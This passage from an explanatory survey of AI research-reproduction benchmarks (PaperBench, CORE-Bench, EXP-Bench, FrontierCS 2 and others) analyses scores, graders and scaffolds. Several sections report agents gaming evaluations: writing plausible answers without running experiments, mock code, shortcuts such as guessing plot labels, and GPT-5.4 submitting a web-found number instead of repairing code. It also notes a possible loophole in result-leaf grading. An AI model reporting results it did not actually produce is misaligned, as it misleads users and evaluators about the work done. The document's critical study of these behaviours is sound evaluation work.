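Scores also varied widely between attempts. With BasicAgent, o1 scored 44.8%, 22.9% and 9.8% in three runs on the same paper. Averaging over 20 papers and three runs smooths out much of this variation, but a single run on a few papers is weak evidence of how well an agent performs.

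### The comparison with PhDs

The human figure of 41.4% comes from a small experiment. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who held or were studying for a PhD in machine learning, and assigned them to the papers they felt most confident about. Four papers each received three independent attempts. The participants worked part-time over up to four weeks, with the same addendum as the agents and usually the same kind of GPU. They could also use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the figure reflects what people could do with the AI assistants of 2025.

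After a week, the team graded the attempts and let only the best of the three for each paper continue. One of those attempts ended at 24 hours, so the 48-hour comparison covers the other three papers. The hours include time when experiments ran unattended. On the same three papers, o1 scored 26.6%. It led in the early hours, while the PhDs were probably still reading, but they overtook it after about 24 hours.

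Counting the best of three attempts and letting the humans work on papers they felt confident about both favour them. The 48-hour limit works against them, because the team expects a full replication to take an expert at least several days. The 41.4% is therefore a rough reference point and does not measure what an expert could eventually achieve.

The PhDs also did much better at writing code than at matching results, scoring 72.4% on code leaves and 8.9% on result leaves. Lack of time probably contributed to their low result scores. Low result scores in this benchmark are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of a weakness specific to AI.

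### How far to trust the judge

PaperBench's LLM judge grades one leaf at a time. It receives the paper, the addendum, the leaf's requirement and the relevant files. If the submission is too long for its context window, the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top-ranked ones.

To test the judge, Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared their marks with the judge's. They measured agreement by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's passes that were deserved) and recall (the share of deserved passes that the judge awarded). A judge that marked at random scored 0.49. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.83 for about $66 per submission. The larger o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830, so the team chose o3-mini.

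The judge also had an accuracy of 83%, so it marked about one leaf in six wrongly. Random errors would mostly cancel out over hundreds of leaves, but consistent leniency would not. The judge was best on result leaves, with an F1 of 0.94, and worst on code leaves, with an F1 of 0.72, and agents earn nearly all their points on code leaves.

For result leaves, the judge receives the script, its log and the output files but not the rest of the source code. A program that only printed the published numbers might therefore pass these leaves, although it should fail the code leaves. The team says it cannot rule out loopholes. The 2025 agents evidently gained little from this one, since their result scores were close to zero.

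### Code-Dev: grading code without running it

Starace and colleagues estimate that a 12-hour o1 run costs about $400 per paper in model fees, or $8,000 for all 20, before grading. To lower the cost, they also released *PaperBench Code-Dev*, in which the judge marks only the code leaves and nobody runs the script. It needs no GPU and cuts the cost of grading from $66 to about $10 per paper.

On Code-Dev, o1 scored 43.4%, close to its 43.3% on the code leaves of the full benchmark. A Code-Dev score is therefore comparable to the "code written" column in the table above, not to the overall scores. The team found a weak correlation (0.48) between o1's scores on the two versions. They fitted the line full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 5 points, which means a perfect Code-Dev score would correspond to 50% on the full benchmark. The line comes from one model in 2025 and may not hold for later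 ones, but it agrees with the estimate that code leaves account for about half the weight.

Code-Dev became popular with researchers who build systems to turn papers into code. *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists mean scores for three of these systems: 45.1 for PaperCoder, 63.2 for Deep-Reproducer and 73.5 for DeepCode. The paper's own system, ReproAgent, scored 73.7 using Claude Sonnet 4.5.

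ReproAgent tries to prevent what Hu and colleagues call runnable but unfaithful code. Such code finishes without errors and prints plausible numbers, but it may use a standard training procedure instead of the paper's, or a slightly different loss function. They attribute this partly to the length of the task, since an agent may forget what it read many steps earlier, and partly to details the paper leaves out, such as library defaults and the conventions of earlier work.

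The system works in four stages:

1. It divides the paper into sections and lists every passage that calls for code, such as a formula, a training setting or a reported measure. It also searches related repositories for code that could fill in missing details, but not the authors' own.
2. It assigns each requirement to particular files and then fixes the list, so that later steps cannot quietly drop an item.
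3. It writes the files one by one, recording which lines fulfil which requirement.
4. It checks each requirement against the code, runs some tests and repairs the files that fail, for up to five rounds.

For the plant-disease paper, the list would include the network's layers and the test accuracy but could not include the unreported crop. The search of related repositories might still suggest it.

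The 0.2-point difference between ReproAgent and DeepCode is too small to show which is better, because Hu and colleagues ran their system only once per paper and took the rival scores from other publications. Neither score is comparable to the 21.0% for Claude or the 41.4% for the PhDs, which include execution and results. Hu and colleagues make this mistake in their own table, where the scores for Claude with BasicAgent on the first two papers, 16.6 and 24.8, are the full-benchmark scores that Starace and colleagues published for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 51-point gain the table shows for ReproAgent on the first paper therefore comes from comparing a newer model tested without execution with an older model tested with it.

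Code-Dev can catch code that runs but departs from the paper, as long as the judge detects the departure. Hu and colleagues cite research in which even strong language models found only 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their released code. Code-Dev cannot catch code that looks faithful but doesn't run. ReproAgent runs its code during repairs, but it gets no direct credit for this.

### Code-Dev scores above 90%

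By August 2026, general models with a plain scaffold had overtaken these specialised systems. Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model-building team, published the following scores when it released Qwen3.8.

| Model | Code-Dev score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 64.8 |

The original table labels these scores "PaperBench", but according to a footnote they come from Code-Dev with BasicAgent and are averaged over three runs of up to 12 hours. A reader who missed the footnote could conclude that Qwen3.8-Max had more than doubled the PhDs' score. The scores should instead be compared with the 72.4% that the PhDs reached on code leaves. The best models have clearly passed that too, although the human figure covers only three papers.

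Qwen also changed the judge, using Claude Opus 4.6 instead of o3-mini, and the choice of judge can greatly affect scores. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI-written papers in which the share judged comparable to the human originals rose from 13.64% to 81.82% when the judging model changed. The effect should be smaller in PaperBench because each leaf of its rubric covers a much narrower question, but a difference of a few points between a 2025 score and a 2026 score could still come from the judge.

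The high scores may also come from memorisation. The original code for almost all 20 papers is public. Starace and colleagues thought in 2025 that the papers were too recent for models to have learned the code in training, but warned that this could change. The papers were more than two years old when Qwen published its scores. Banning a website doesn't help if the model has already memorised its contents, and memorised code would help most with the leaves that Code-Dev grades. OpenAI keeps a further set of papers for its own use, and comparing scores on those papers with scores on the public ones could show how much memorisation contributes.

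Code-Dev is approaching *saturation*, the point at which the best agents all score too high for a benchmark to separate them. A score of 93% may be closer to the practical maximum than it looks, since even the original authors' code might not score 100%.

### Full PaperBench in 2026

Scores that include running the code are much scarcer. No developer seems to have published a score on all 20 papers for a 2026 model. OpenAI had moved to a smaller version by August 2025. Its system card for GPT-5, the safety report published with the model, uses ten papers that each need less than 10 GB of outside data, and the agent cannot browse the web. In December 2025, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2-Codex described that model as the company's best so far on the same ten papers. These results can be used to compare OpenAI's models with one another, but they are not comparable with the 21.0% from the full set.

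OpenAI's system card for its next Codex model, GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, no longer included PaperBench. OpenAI used only two evaluations, both based on its own work, to test whether the model could speed up AI research. The model had to reproduce code changes from an internal repository in one and diagnose problems that had delayed OpenAI's projects in the other.

The most recent scores with execution come from *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), which tests whether agents can work for as long as a user asks. Its 222 tasks include three PaperBench papers, each with three requested working times. Across the set, these times range from five minutes to about three hours and twenty minutes. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran each submission's script before grading it.

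| Model | Mean score (%) | Runs with a score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 35.1 | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.8 | 9 of 9 |

The ranking is unreliable because more than half of Astra's runs have no score, and those runs may have been better or worse than the scored ones. The judge was GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also graded two submissions with the older o3, and the two judges agreed on 97% of the leaves, so changing the judge probably had only a small effect.

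GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.5% on Code-Dev and 31.8% here. Much of this 59-point gap comes from the weights rather than the difficulty of running experiments. If code leaves carry about half of the weight, an agent with a 90% code score would get about 45 to 50 points on the full benchmark even if nothing ran. Sol scored lower than that, so unless the three papers give code unusually little weight, its code must have been less complete in these runs, likely because of the short working times. An overall score also doesn't show how many results the agents matched.

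The scripts have changed since 2025, when the average one finished in five and a half minutes. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave each script four hours on an H100, a much faster GPU than the A10, and 6 of the 19 they graded were still running when the time ran out. Some may have been stuck, but the others were probably running much longer experiments than the 2025 scripts did.

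## Setting difficulty by withholding code or giving hints, from 2025

CORE-Bench gives the agent all of a paper's code, and PaperBench gives it none. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 fall between the two. They delete part of a working repository, and the agent has to write the missing part. Deleting more makes the task harder, so the difficulty can be varied while the papers and grading stay the same.

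### Removing functions one at a time

AutoExperiment, from Carnegie Mellon University, is the simplest design of this kind. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) started with four papers that participants in the machine-learning reproducibility challenge had already reproduced. They picked 85 functions, averaging 26 lines each, that the experiments in the four papers' repositories depend on. A function is a named block of code that does one job. For each task, they removed the code inside *n* functions in one repository.

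The agent gets the incomplete repository, the paper with its numerical results removed, and the command that runs the experiment. It has to write the missing functions, run the command and report the results. It passes if every result is within 5% of the original code's result. For the leaf paper, the function that builds the network might be missing when *n* = 1. When *n* = 3, the functions that load the photographs and calculate the accuracy might be missing too.

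There are 85 possible tasks with one function missing and 275,990 with five, because any five functions from the same repository can be removed to make a task. Kim and colleagues used all 85 single-function tasks and a random sample of 94 to 100 tasks at each higher level, for a total of 477. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model passed.

| Model | One function missing | Two functions missing |
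|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.3 | 8.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1 | 2.1 |

Scores kept falling as more functions went missing, and most models were close to zero at *n* = 5.

Simple multiplication explains most of this drop. An agent with an independent 36.5% chance of getting each function right would get two right 13.3% of the time and five right 0.6% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 9 of the 94 two-function tasks, compared with the 12 or 13 this calculation predicts. The other three models also passed fewer than predicted, though each of the four shortfalls was only a few tasks. The agent may have done worse because it had the same 50 steps, 30 minutes and $1 for twice the work, and because it had more results to match. Each task includes every experiment that uses any of the missing functions, so the average number of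 experiments rises from six with one function missing to almost nine with two.

The mix of papers may also change with *n*. One repository supplies 33 of the 85 functions, or 39% of the single-function tasks, but 86% of the possible five-function tasks, because the number of combinations grows fastest for the largest repository. Unless Kim and colleagues balanced their random samples by paper, the scores at *n* = 5 come mostly from one paper, and part of the decline could come from that paper being harder.

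Even at *n* = 5, the agent writes only about 130 lines, and the rest is the authors' code. Kim and colleagues describe their scale as ranging from re-running to full re-implementation, but all the levels they tested are near the re-running end.

### Retrying and debugging

On the single-function tasks, GPT-4o scored 35.3% pass@1 and 48.2% pass@5, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 31.8% and 42.2%. GPT-4o's pass@5 would have been 89% if its attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed on every task. As on CORE-Bench, agents mostly failed on the same tasks each time.

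Reaching the pass@5 score in practice also requires someone to tell which of the five attempts is right. Kim and colleagues had the model choose among its own attempts, which helped somewhat, but the results were still well below pass@5.

Debugging within a single attempt made a larger difference, at least for GPT-4o. Kim and colleagues compared their normal agent, which chooses its own steps, with a fixed procedure that retrieves relevant text and code, fills in the function once and runs the experiment. GPT-4o passed 8.3% of tasks with the fixed procedure and 35.3% with the agent. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, went from 27.8% to 33.3%. Its gain was probably two tasks, because the o3-mini percentages are possible with a set of 36 tasks but not with 85.

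The agents' first version of the code crashed 69.4% of the time. In 29.1% of runs, the agent got crashing code to work, and in 18.6% the repaired code was also correct. Since 18.6% is about half of the agents' usual pass rate, a benchmark that allowed only one try at running the code would miss much of what they can do.

### How much the remaining code gives away

Kim and colleagues also tested GPT-4o without the paper. With one function missing, it passed 34.1% of the tasks, compared with 35.3% when it had the paper, a difference of one task. The agent could often work out what the missing function should do from the surrounding code, because calls to it in other functions showed its inputs and required outputs. Even with the paper, the agents often imitated the style of the neighbouring code more than they followed the text.

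The single-function tasks are therefore a weak test of whether an agent can implement a method by reading about it. The paper matters more as more of the surrounding code is removed. Without the paper, GPT-4o's score fell faster as *n* rose, and it solved no tasks at *n* = 4. This is expected, but the evidence is thin. Even with the paper, GPT-4o passed only 8.5% of the two-function tasks, so the comparison at higher *n* depends on a handful of solved tasks.

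A second benchmark, *LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), tested the opposite change, taking away the code and leaving the paper. It has 28 tasks from 23 papers on language models. Twelve researchers in the field chose the papers, got each repository running, emptied one or more functions per task, and wrote instructions on what each function should do. Each task has about three unit tests, which run the agent's function on fixed inputs and check its outputs. The agent must pass all of them.

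Yan and colleagues tested each model in two ways. In one, they pasted the paper's text and the relevant code into a single prompt. In the other, they gave the model a folder containing the paper and the repository, and had it work using OpenHands, an open coding agent. They then repeated the OpenHands test without the repository. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which all unit tests passed.

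| Model | Single prompt | OpenHands, paper and repository | OpenHands, paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 25.0 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.9 | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 | 35.7 | 39.3 |

One task is worth 3.6 points, so without the repository GPT-4o solved one fewer task, GPT-4.1 solved the same number and o4-mini solved one more. Yan and colleagues suggest that most of the missing functions need little from other files. Together with the AutoExperiment result, this suggests that models can often recover a single function from either source, and that withholding one source does not make the task much harder.

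The agents succeeded on two to four fewer tasks than the single prompt. They had to find the relevant code themselves, while Yan and colleagues had already found it for the single prompt, so this result does not necessarily contradict the benefit of interaction in AutoExperiment.

The grading method affected the scores more than either change did. GPT-4.1's single-prompt answers passed the tests on 12 of the 28 tasks, but human graders rated only nine answers completely correct, and an LLM judge only two. Three test cases may let some wrong code through. Yan and colleagues attribute more of the gap to the judge, which compared each answer with the authors' code and tended to mark down correct code that looked different.

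These designs also leave out installation, which stopped many agents on CORE-Bench's Hard tier. AutoExperiment gives agents installed libraries and the right command to run, and LMR-Bench runs its tests in environments that the annotators prepared. This helps with controlled comparisons, because a broken installation is unlikely to explain why an agent does worse with two functions missing than with one. But the scores overestimate how well agents would do with the same papers and an ordinary repository.

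### Varying the hints instead of the code

Benchmark builders can also leave the code intact and vary how much they tell the agent about the change it should make. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) does this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. The agent starts from one record's published training script and has to reproduce the next record's speed-up, either without help or with hints in three formats: pseudocode, a prose description and a short paper-like write-up.

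The score is the fraction of the speed-up that the agent recovers, so an unchanged script scores zero. If the next record cut the training time from ten minutes to eight and the agent's script takes nine, the score is 0.5.

Without hints, agents often ended up with effectively unchanged code. With hints, o3-mini generally recovered at least as much as the other models at every hint level, although it did slightly worse than they did without hints. But when DeepSeek's R1 was given hints, it wrote scripts that scored lower than unchanged code. Hints do not always make a task easier, perhaps because a weak model that is given one is more likely to attempt a change it can't get working.

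Agents also found later records harder to reproduce than earlier ones. The starting scripts for later records already include the obvious improvements, and those that remain may be more specialised. Difficulty therefore depends on both the hint level and the record, so two agents given the same kind of hint may face very different tasks.

### How 20% at each stage becomes 0.5% overall

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the research process. It has 461 tasks from 51 papers presented at NeurIPS and ICLR in 2024. Language models extracted the experiments, and people checked them. The agent gets a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's repository, with the relevant scripts and often the README removed. It is not allowed to open the paper. It has to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion, normally within 40 minutes.

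An LLM judge marks the design, the code and the conclusion against the original study, and a separate program checks whether the code runs. In their summary, Kon and colleagues report that scores on single aspects reach 20 to 35% and that 0.5% of experiments are complete and correct. The table shows their two best agents, both using OpenHands. The last column is the product of the four scores.

| Model | Design | Code | Code runs | Conclusion | All four correct | Product |
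|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18.4 | 20.3 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 13.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Multiplying the success rates of the stages shows why complete experiments are so rare. An agent with a 20% chance of passing each of four independent stages completes 0.16% of experiments. At 80% per stage it completes 41%, and at 95% it completes 81%. The score on a benchmark that counts only complete successes can therefore stay near zero during years of steady progress and then rise quickly.

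The products in the table are only a rough guide, because the separate scores for design, code and conclusion are averages of partial credit. An average of 20% for design could mean that the agent got a fifth of the designs entirely right, or that it met a fifth of the criteria for every design and got none entirely right. The share of perfect designs can't be higher than the average score but can be much lower, so if the stages were independent, the product would be an upper limit on complete successes.

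Both agents did better than that limit, which suggests that the stages are not independent. Some experiments are probably easier at every stage, so an agent that designs one correctly is also more likely to code it correctly. In the extreme case, where an agent passes every stage on the same fifth of the tasks, its overall success would be 20%. The evidence for such a link is weak, though, because the scores of 0.5% and 0.4% correspond to only two complete successes in 420 runs and one in 235. Kon and colleagues also limited their test of whether the code ran to some of the tasks, so the four scores do not all come from the same set.

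Success at one stage can also be associated with failure at another. With Amazon's Nova Pro model, OpenHands scored 19.5% for code, and 26.8% of its programs ran. If the two results were independent, about three of the 56 programs would have been both correct and runnable, but none were. Kon and colleagues note that incorrect or mock code can run without trouble. A program that omits the difficult part of an experiment has less code that can crash.

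Multiplication gives the right answer without any assumption of independence if the rate for each stage includes only the attempts that passed the earlier ones. Kon and colleagues applied their checks cumulatively in this way, averaging over agents. With only a check for forbidden behaviour, such as opening the paper or inventing data, the score was 20.6%. It fell to 3.7% when they also required a correct design and conclusion, to 0.4% with correct code, and to 0.2% when the code had to run. About half of the attempts that were right in every other respect also ran. That is far higher than the share of all programs that ran for any single agent, which was 33.2% at best. (The half is approximate, since both percentages are tiny and rounded.)

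Of the stages after the first check, the code stage eliminated the largest share of attempts, with about one in nine surviving. The most common fault Kon and colleagues found in the code was a missing component, such as a data-augmentation technique the method required. Agents using OpenHands also often wrote plausible answers without running the experiment. These answers can earn marks for design and conclusion, so the separate scores make the agents look closer to completing an experiment than they were.

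### Beating the authors' code in 2026

*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the deletion method to much stronger agents, with a different goal. The team, based largely at UC Berkeley, built 48 tasks, all but one from published papers. They delete the code for a paper's main contribution, leave everything it depends on, and ask the agent to write something that performs better than the deleted code. The tasks cover 13 areas of computer science, and only 15 concern machine learning or the systems that run it.

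The agent has five hours to work. It has no internet access, so it can't download the original code. It may submit versions as it works and receives a score for each on a development set. At the end it picks one version, which the judge compares with the original code on a final set that includes unseen data. The agent passes only if it meets the threshold on every measure and every test in that set.

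Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks, or 58%. The other 11 models in the original evaluation each passed fewer than half, and every model failed the same 16 tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, reported in early December that the leaderboard had grown to 20 models, with Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon on 26 passes each. Argon was among the original 12, so its score probably comes from a later run. Each model in the original evaluation tried each task only once, so a two-task lead could easily disappear on a second try.

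The pass rule has the same effect as EXP-Bench's combined score. Most attempts that outscored the authors' code overall still failed, because they missed the threshold on at least one measure or test. In Mang and colleagues' statistical model, each attempt has its own shift that raises or lowers its chances on all the measures together, so the outcomes are not independent. The fitted shifts are large. For a task with three separate measures and an even chance on each, the fitted model gives about a 28% chance of passing, compared with 12.5% if the outcomes were independent.

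Beating a published result is different from reproducing it. A reproduction has a target, and a result above or below that target is a discrepancy that someone has to explain. If a reproducer's leaf classifier reached 94%, it would beat the published 91.4% but would not show that the authors' method gives 91.4%. Agents in FrontierCS 2 don't have to use the authors' method, and their results are compared with a fresh measurement of the authors' code rather than the numbers printed in the paper.

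One task concerns private information retrieval, which lets someone look up a database entry without the server learning which one. In the paper's version, every reply carries a correction value for each group of entries, though the client needs only one. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced these values with two checksums, from which the client can recover the value it needs. According to Faisal, this made the lookups 27% smaller. The change is useful but doesn't reproduce any of the paper's results.

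A winning program can also do less than the original. In another task, agents have to design a faster circuit for choosing which data packet a network device sends next. Claude Opus 5.5's design was the fastest, but it used far more of the chip than some rival designs and can't handle priority queues as large as those the original was designed for. Neither drawback counts toward the final score, so the design ranked first.

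Conversely, an agent that reproduced the authors' work perfectly could fail. One task involves a method for speeding up video generation, and the agent's code must run in at most 96% of the time that the authors' code takes, so restoring the deleted code exactly would be too slow. This rule gives some protection against memorisation, since an agent that had learned the public code in training would still have to improve on it. It also means that a failure on FrontierCS 2 is not evidence that the agent couldn't re-implement the paper. No model passed the video task, although most of their attempts were faster than the authors' code on every clip. GPT-6 Astra came nearest to passing. Its videos were also closer on average to the output of the slow, exact method, but it failed because the image quality in two clips fell outside the permitted range.

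## How the hard tier of re-running code was solved, 2025 to 2026

On CORE-Bench's Hard tier, where an agent must install and run a paper's released code without a Dockerfile, the best agent in September 2024 succeeded on 21.5% of the papers. In December 2025, the benchmark's creators declared the tier solved after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 95%. Models improved over those fifteen months, but more than half of the increase came in about a week, while the model stayed the same.

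### One model, three scores

By 2025 the Princeton team was testing new models on the Hard tier as part of a larger project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. According to Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, earlier tests had rarely compared models in the same scaffold, and only two of the nine benchmarks they chose had results for four or more of their models in a single scaffold. They therefore built standard scaffolds and ran every model in them. For CORE-Bench the main scaffold was CORE-Agent, which the team had rebuilt on a different software library since 2024.

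In CORE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.2%, below the older Claude Opus 4.1's 51.1%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then tried Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, and told the team it did far better. He had also found mistakes in the grading. The team spent three days checking his results, which Kapoor (2025) reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

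| Set-up for Claude Opus 4.5 | Papers passed | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, automatic grading | 19 of 45 | 42.2 |
| Claude Code, automatic grading | 35 of 45 | 77.8 |
| Claude Code, grading corrected by hand | 42 of 44 | 95.5 |

The new scaffold raised the score by 36 points, and the corrected grading raised it by about 18. (Kapoor mentions eight regraded answers, which would make 43 passes, so one of the counts may be off by one.) The team published no corrected score for the CORE-Agent run, which might also have gained from regrading. Comparing 42% with 95% therefore overstates the scaffold's effect.

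### Right answers marked wrong

Many of the grading errors came from rules that were too strict. When the team's three manual runs gave identical results, an agent could fail over a tiny difference in the last decimal places. Some questions had more than one reasonable answer. Nadgir and colleagues, who examined the whole tier in 2026, describe a question about an accuracy that the code writes in full to a text file but rounds in a figure. The reference answer came from the figure, so an agent that read the text file failed. Another question asked for the best accuracy on a test dataset without naming the dataset. A third asked for the highest value on an axis, but its reference answer was the lowest.

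These errors went unnoticed in 2024 because agents rarely got far enough to encounter them. An agent that gets the code running for one paper in five would reach only one or two of the eight faulty questions, and its failures on them would look like its other failures. Opus 4.5 reached most of the faulty questions, and it often solved tasks by valid methods that the team had not expected.

The team found some faults only after several strong agents failed in the same place. For one question, the three manual runs had given the same answer, so the team assumed the answer was fixed. After several agents got it wrong without any visible mistake, the team ran the script twice more and found that the answer varied. Another paper's code downloaded a dataset from an address that no longer worked. The team dropped that paper in December 2025 because no agent could have reproduced it.

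### Answers without a reproduction

Regrading failed answers can only raise a score, so the 95% could still be too high if agents had passed some tasks without reproducing anything. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir and colleagues looked for both correct answers marked as failures and passes that agents hadn't earned. They used a language model to search the agents' logs, which record every command and its output, and then read the failed and suspicious runs by hand.

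Four of the 15 tasks with errors also had shortcuts, as did 16 other tasks, so 31 of the 45 needed attention. The shortcuts threatened the benchmark's *construct validity*, which is how well it measures the ability it is meant to measure. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess because the plotting library assigns colours in a standard order. Another asked how many replies to a critique defended the original study's methods, which an agent could answer by counting rows in a data file. Nadgir and colleagues did not object when an agent ran only the scripts it needed to answer the question, since that still reproduces the result.

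*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists the same two kinds of distortion, inflated and underestimated scores, across many benchmarks. For example, some agents inflated their scores by reproducing figures from text files instead of running the scripts, while CORE-Bench's strict grading underestimated Opus 4.5's score by 17%.

To make *CORE-Bench v1.1*, Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added ten, for a total of 39. The new grader accepts unrounded results and, for some questions, several right answers. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code still scored 89.7%, or 35 of 39 papers, so shortcuts can explain little of its earlier score of 95%. Using CORE-Agent, its successor Opus 4.6 passed all 39. In Codex CLI, OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code, GPT-5.3-Codex missed one paper, as did GPT-5.4 in some settings.

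### A better scaffold for which model?

Carlini ran three other Claude models in Claude Code on the original Hard tier. The table compares results from the leaderboard's pages for *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code*. Where CORE-Agent has two runs with different amounts of reasoning, the table uses the better one.

| Model | CORE-Agent (%) | Claude Code (%) | Change in papers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
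| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3 | 46.7 | +6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1 | 42.2 | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4 | 62.2 | +8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2 | 77.8 | +16 |

Opus 4.1 scored highest of the four models in CORE-Agent and lowest in Claude Code. Each score comes from one run, so Opus 4.1 could have passed four fewer papers in Claude Code by chance, but Opus 4.5 passed 16 more, which is too large a difference to be chance. In a third scaffold, a general-purpose one from the leaderboard team, Opus 4.5 passed only 33.3%, according to the page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*.

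Kapoor was unsure why the newest model gained so much, but suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may get in the way of stronger ones.

The v1.1 scores do not fit either guess neatly. OpenCode, in the third column, is an open-source scaffold.

| Model | CORE-Agent (%) | OpenCode (%) | Developer's own scaffold (%) |
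|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 89.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 82.1 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3 | 84.6 | 94.9 |

For Opus 4.5, the gap between CORE-Agent and Claude Code shrank from 16 papers to three. Opus 4.6, the stronger model, did better in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code, the opposite of what both guesses predict. Time limits may be part of the reason. Nadgir and colleagues allowed CORE-Agent five hours per task and the other scaffolds 45 minutes, and five of Claude Code's seven failures were timeouts. In one, Opus 4.6 had already computed the right number before time ran out. The tasks and the grader had also changed since December, so these results can't show what caused the original 36-point jump.

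With the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 passed 20 of the 39 papers in the CORE-Agent scaffold and 37 in Codex CLI. According to the logs, it used a vision model to read the answer from a figure in 56% of CORE-Agent runs and 1% of Codex CLI runs. Across all models, agents that read a figure after the code had run cleanly passed 93% of the time, compared with about half the time when they turned to a figure because they had abandoned the original code.

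GPT-5.4 handled one paper's image classifier differently in two agent scaffolds, CORE-Agent and Codex CLI. In CORE-Agent, the links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist. Instead of repairing them, the model searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In Codex CLI, it got the script started, but the script crashed because a file path was longer than the operating system allows for one kind of connection between processes. The agent worked out the cause, changed one setting and finished the run.

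Agents that made a targeted repair like this one passed 95% of the time, while agents that rewrote the code from scratch passed 68%. The gap was about the same on the 26 papers where agents tried both approaches, so a tendency to rewrite code on harder papers does not seem to explain it.

A model can get the same score in two scaffolds but pass different papers. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 papers. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each passed every paper in at least one scaffold. The version of a scaffold also matters. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in one release of Codex CLI than in a later one, where the agent ran fewer commands and wrote much less.

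A different benchmark can also reverse the ranking. On v1.1, GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex CLI scored 97.4% and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 92.3%. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* tested the same two pairs on 221 tasks from 54 social-science papers, where Opus 4.6 led 93.4% to 62.1%. The agents in that study could not search the web and received somewhat different prompts. Codex often failed on missing R packages and on file paths that worked only on the original author's computer.

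The difficulty of the Hard tier therefore can't be judged from its tasks alone. Opus 4.5 scored 42% with one scaffold and one grader, and that score was a poor estimate of what the model could do.

### Other fields, repeated runs and cost

High scores on v1.1 could also come from developers tuning their agents to a familiar benchmark. To test this, Nadgir and colleagues built *CORE-Bench OOD* (for "out of distribution"), a set of 19 tasks, mostly from fields that the original did not cover. Ten are from engineering, five from physics, and two each from economics and computer science. Twelve set-ups of Codex CLI, with different models, reasoning levels and numbers of helper agents, each solved between 16 and 19 of the tasks (84.2% to 100%).

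Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the top five set-ups are statistically indistinguishable, but their test is lenient. It treats the 19 tasks as if there were only about four, and would count set-ups almost 29 points apart as indistinguishable. The scores are still high enough to show that agents can re-run code from other fields. But the new tasks keep the structure of the old ones, and the team removed any it found faulty or unsolvable, so they test agents on unfamiliar subjects more than on untidy code.

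Agents have also become more consistent since 2024, when the best one solved only four Hard papers in all three of its runs. Nadgir and colleagues ran five OpenAI models in Codex CLI five more times each on v1.1, and the average pass rate was 93%. The more accurate models were also more consistent.

The agents were much worse at judging their own work. When asked after each run how confident they were, they answered 32% on average. Their confidence fell as more commands failed during the run, but the number of failed commands was unrelated to whether the final answer was right. None of the agents could tell its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance. Someone using such an agent on an unfamiliar paper would get a correct answer most of the time, but couldn't use the agent's stated confidence to identify the wrong ones.

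The cost of reaching a given score has also fallen. On the original Hard tier, the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists Opus 4.1's run in CORE-Agent at $412, or about $9 per paper, and Opus 4.5's run in Claude Code, which scored much higher, at $87, or about $2 per paper. On v1.1, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost roughly 60% less. Nadgir and colleagues argue that researchers should keep using saturated benchmarks for such comparisons instead of simply replacing them.

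### People with and without an agent

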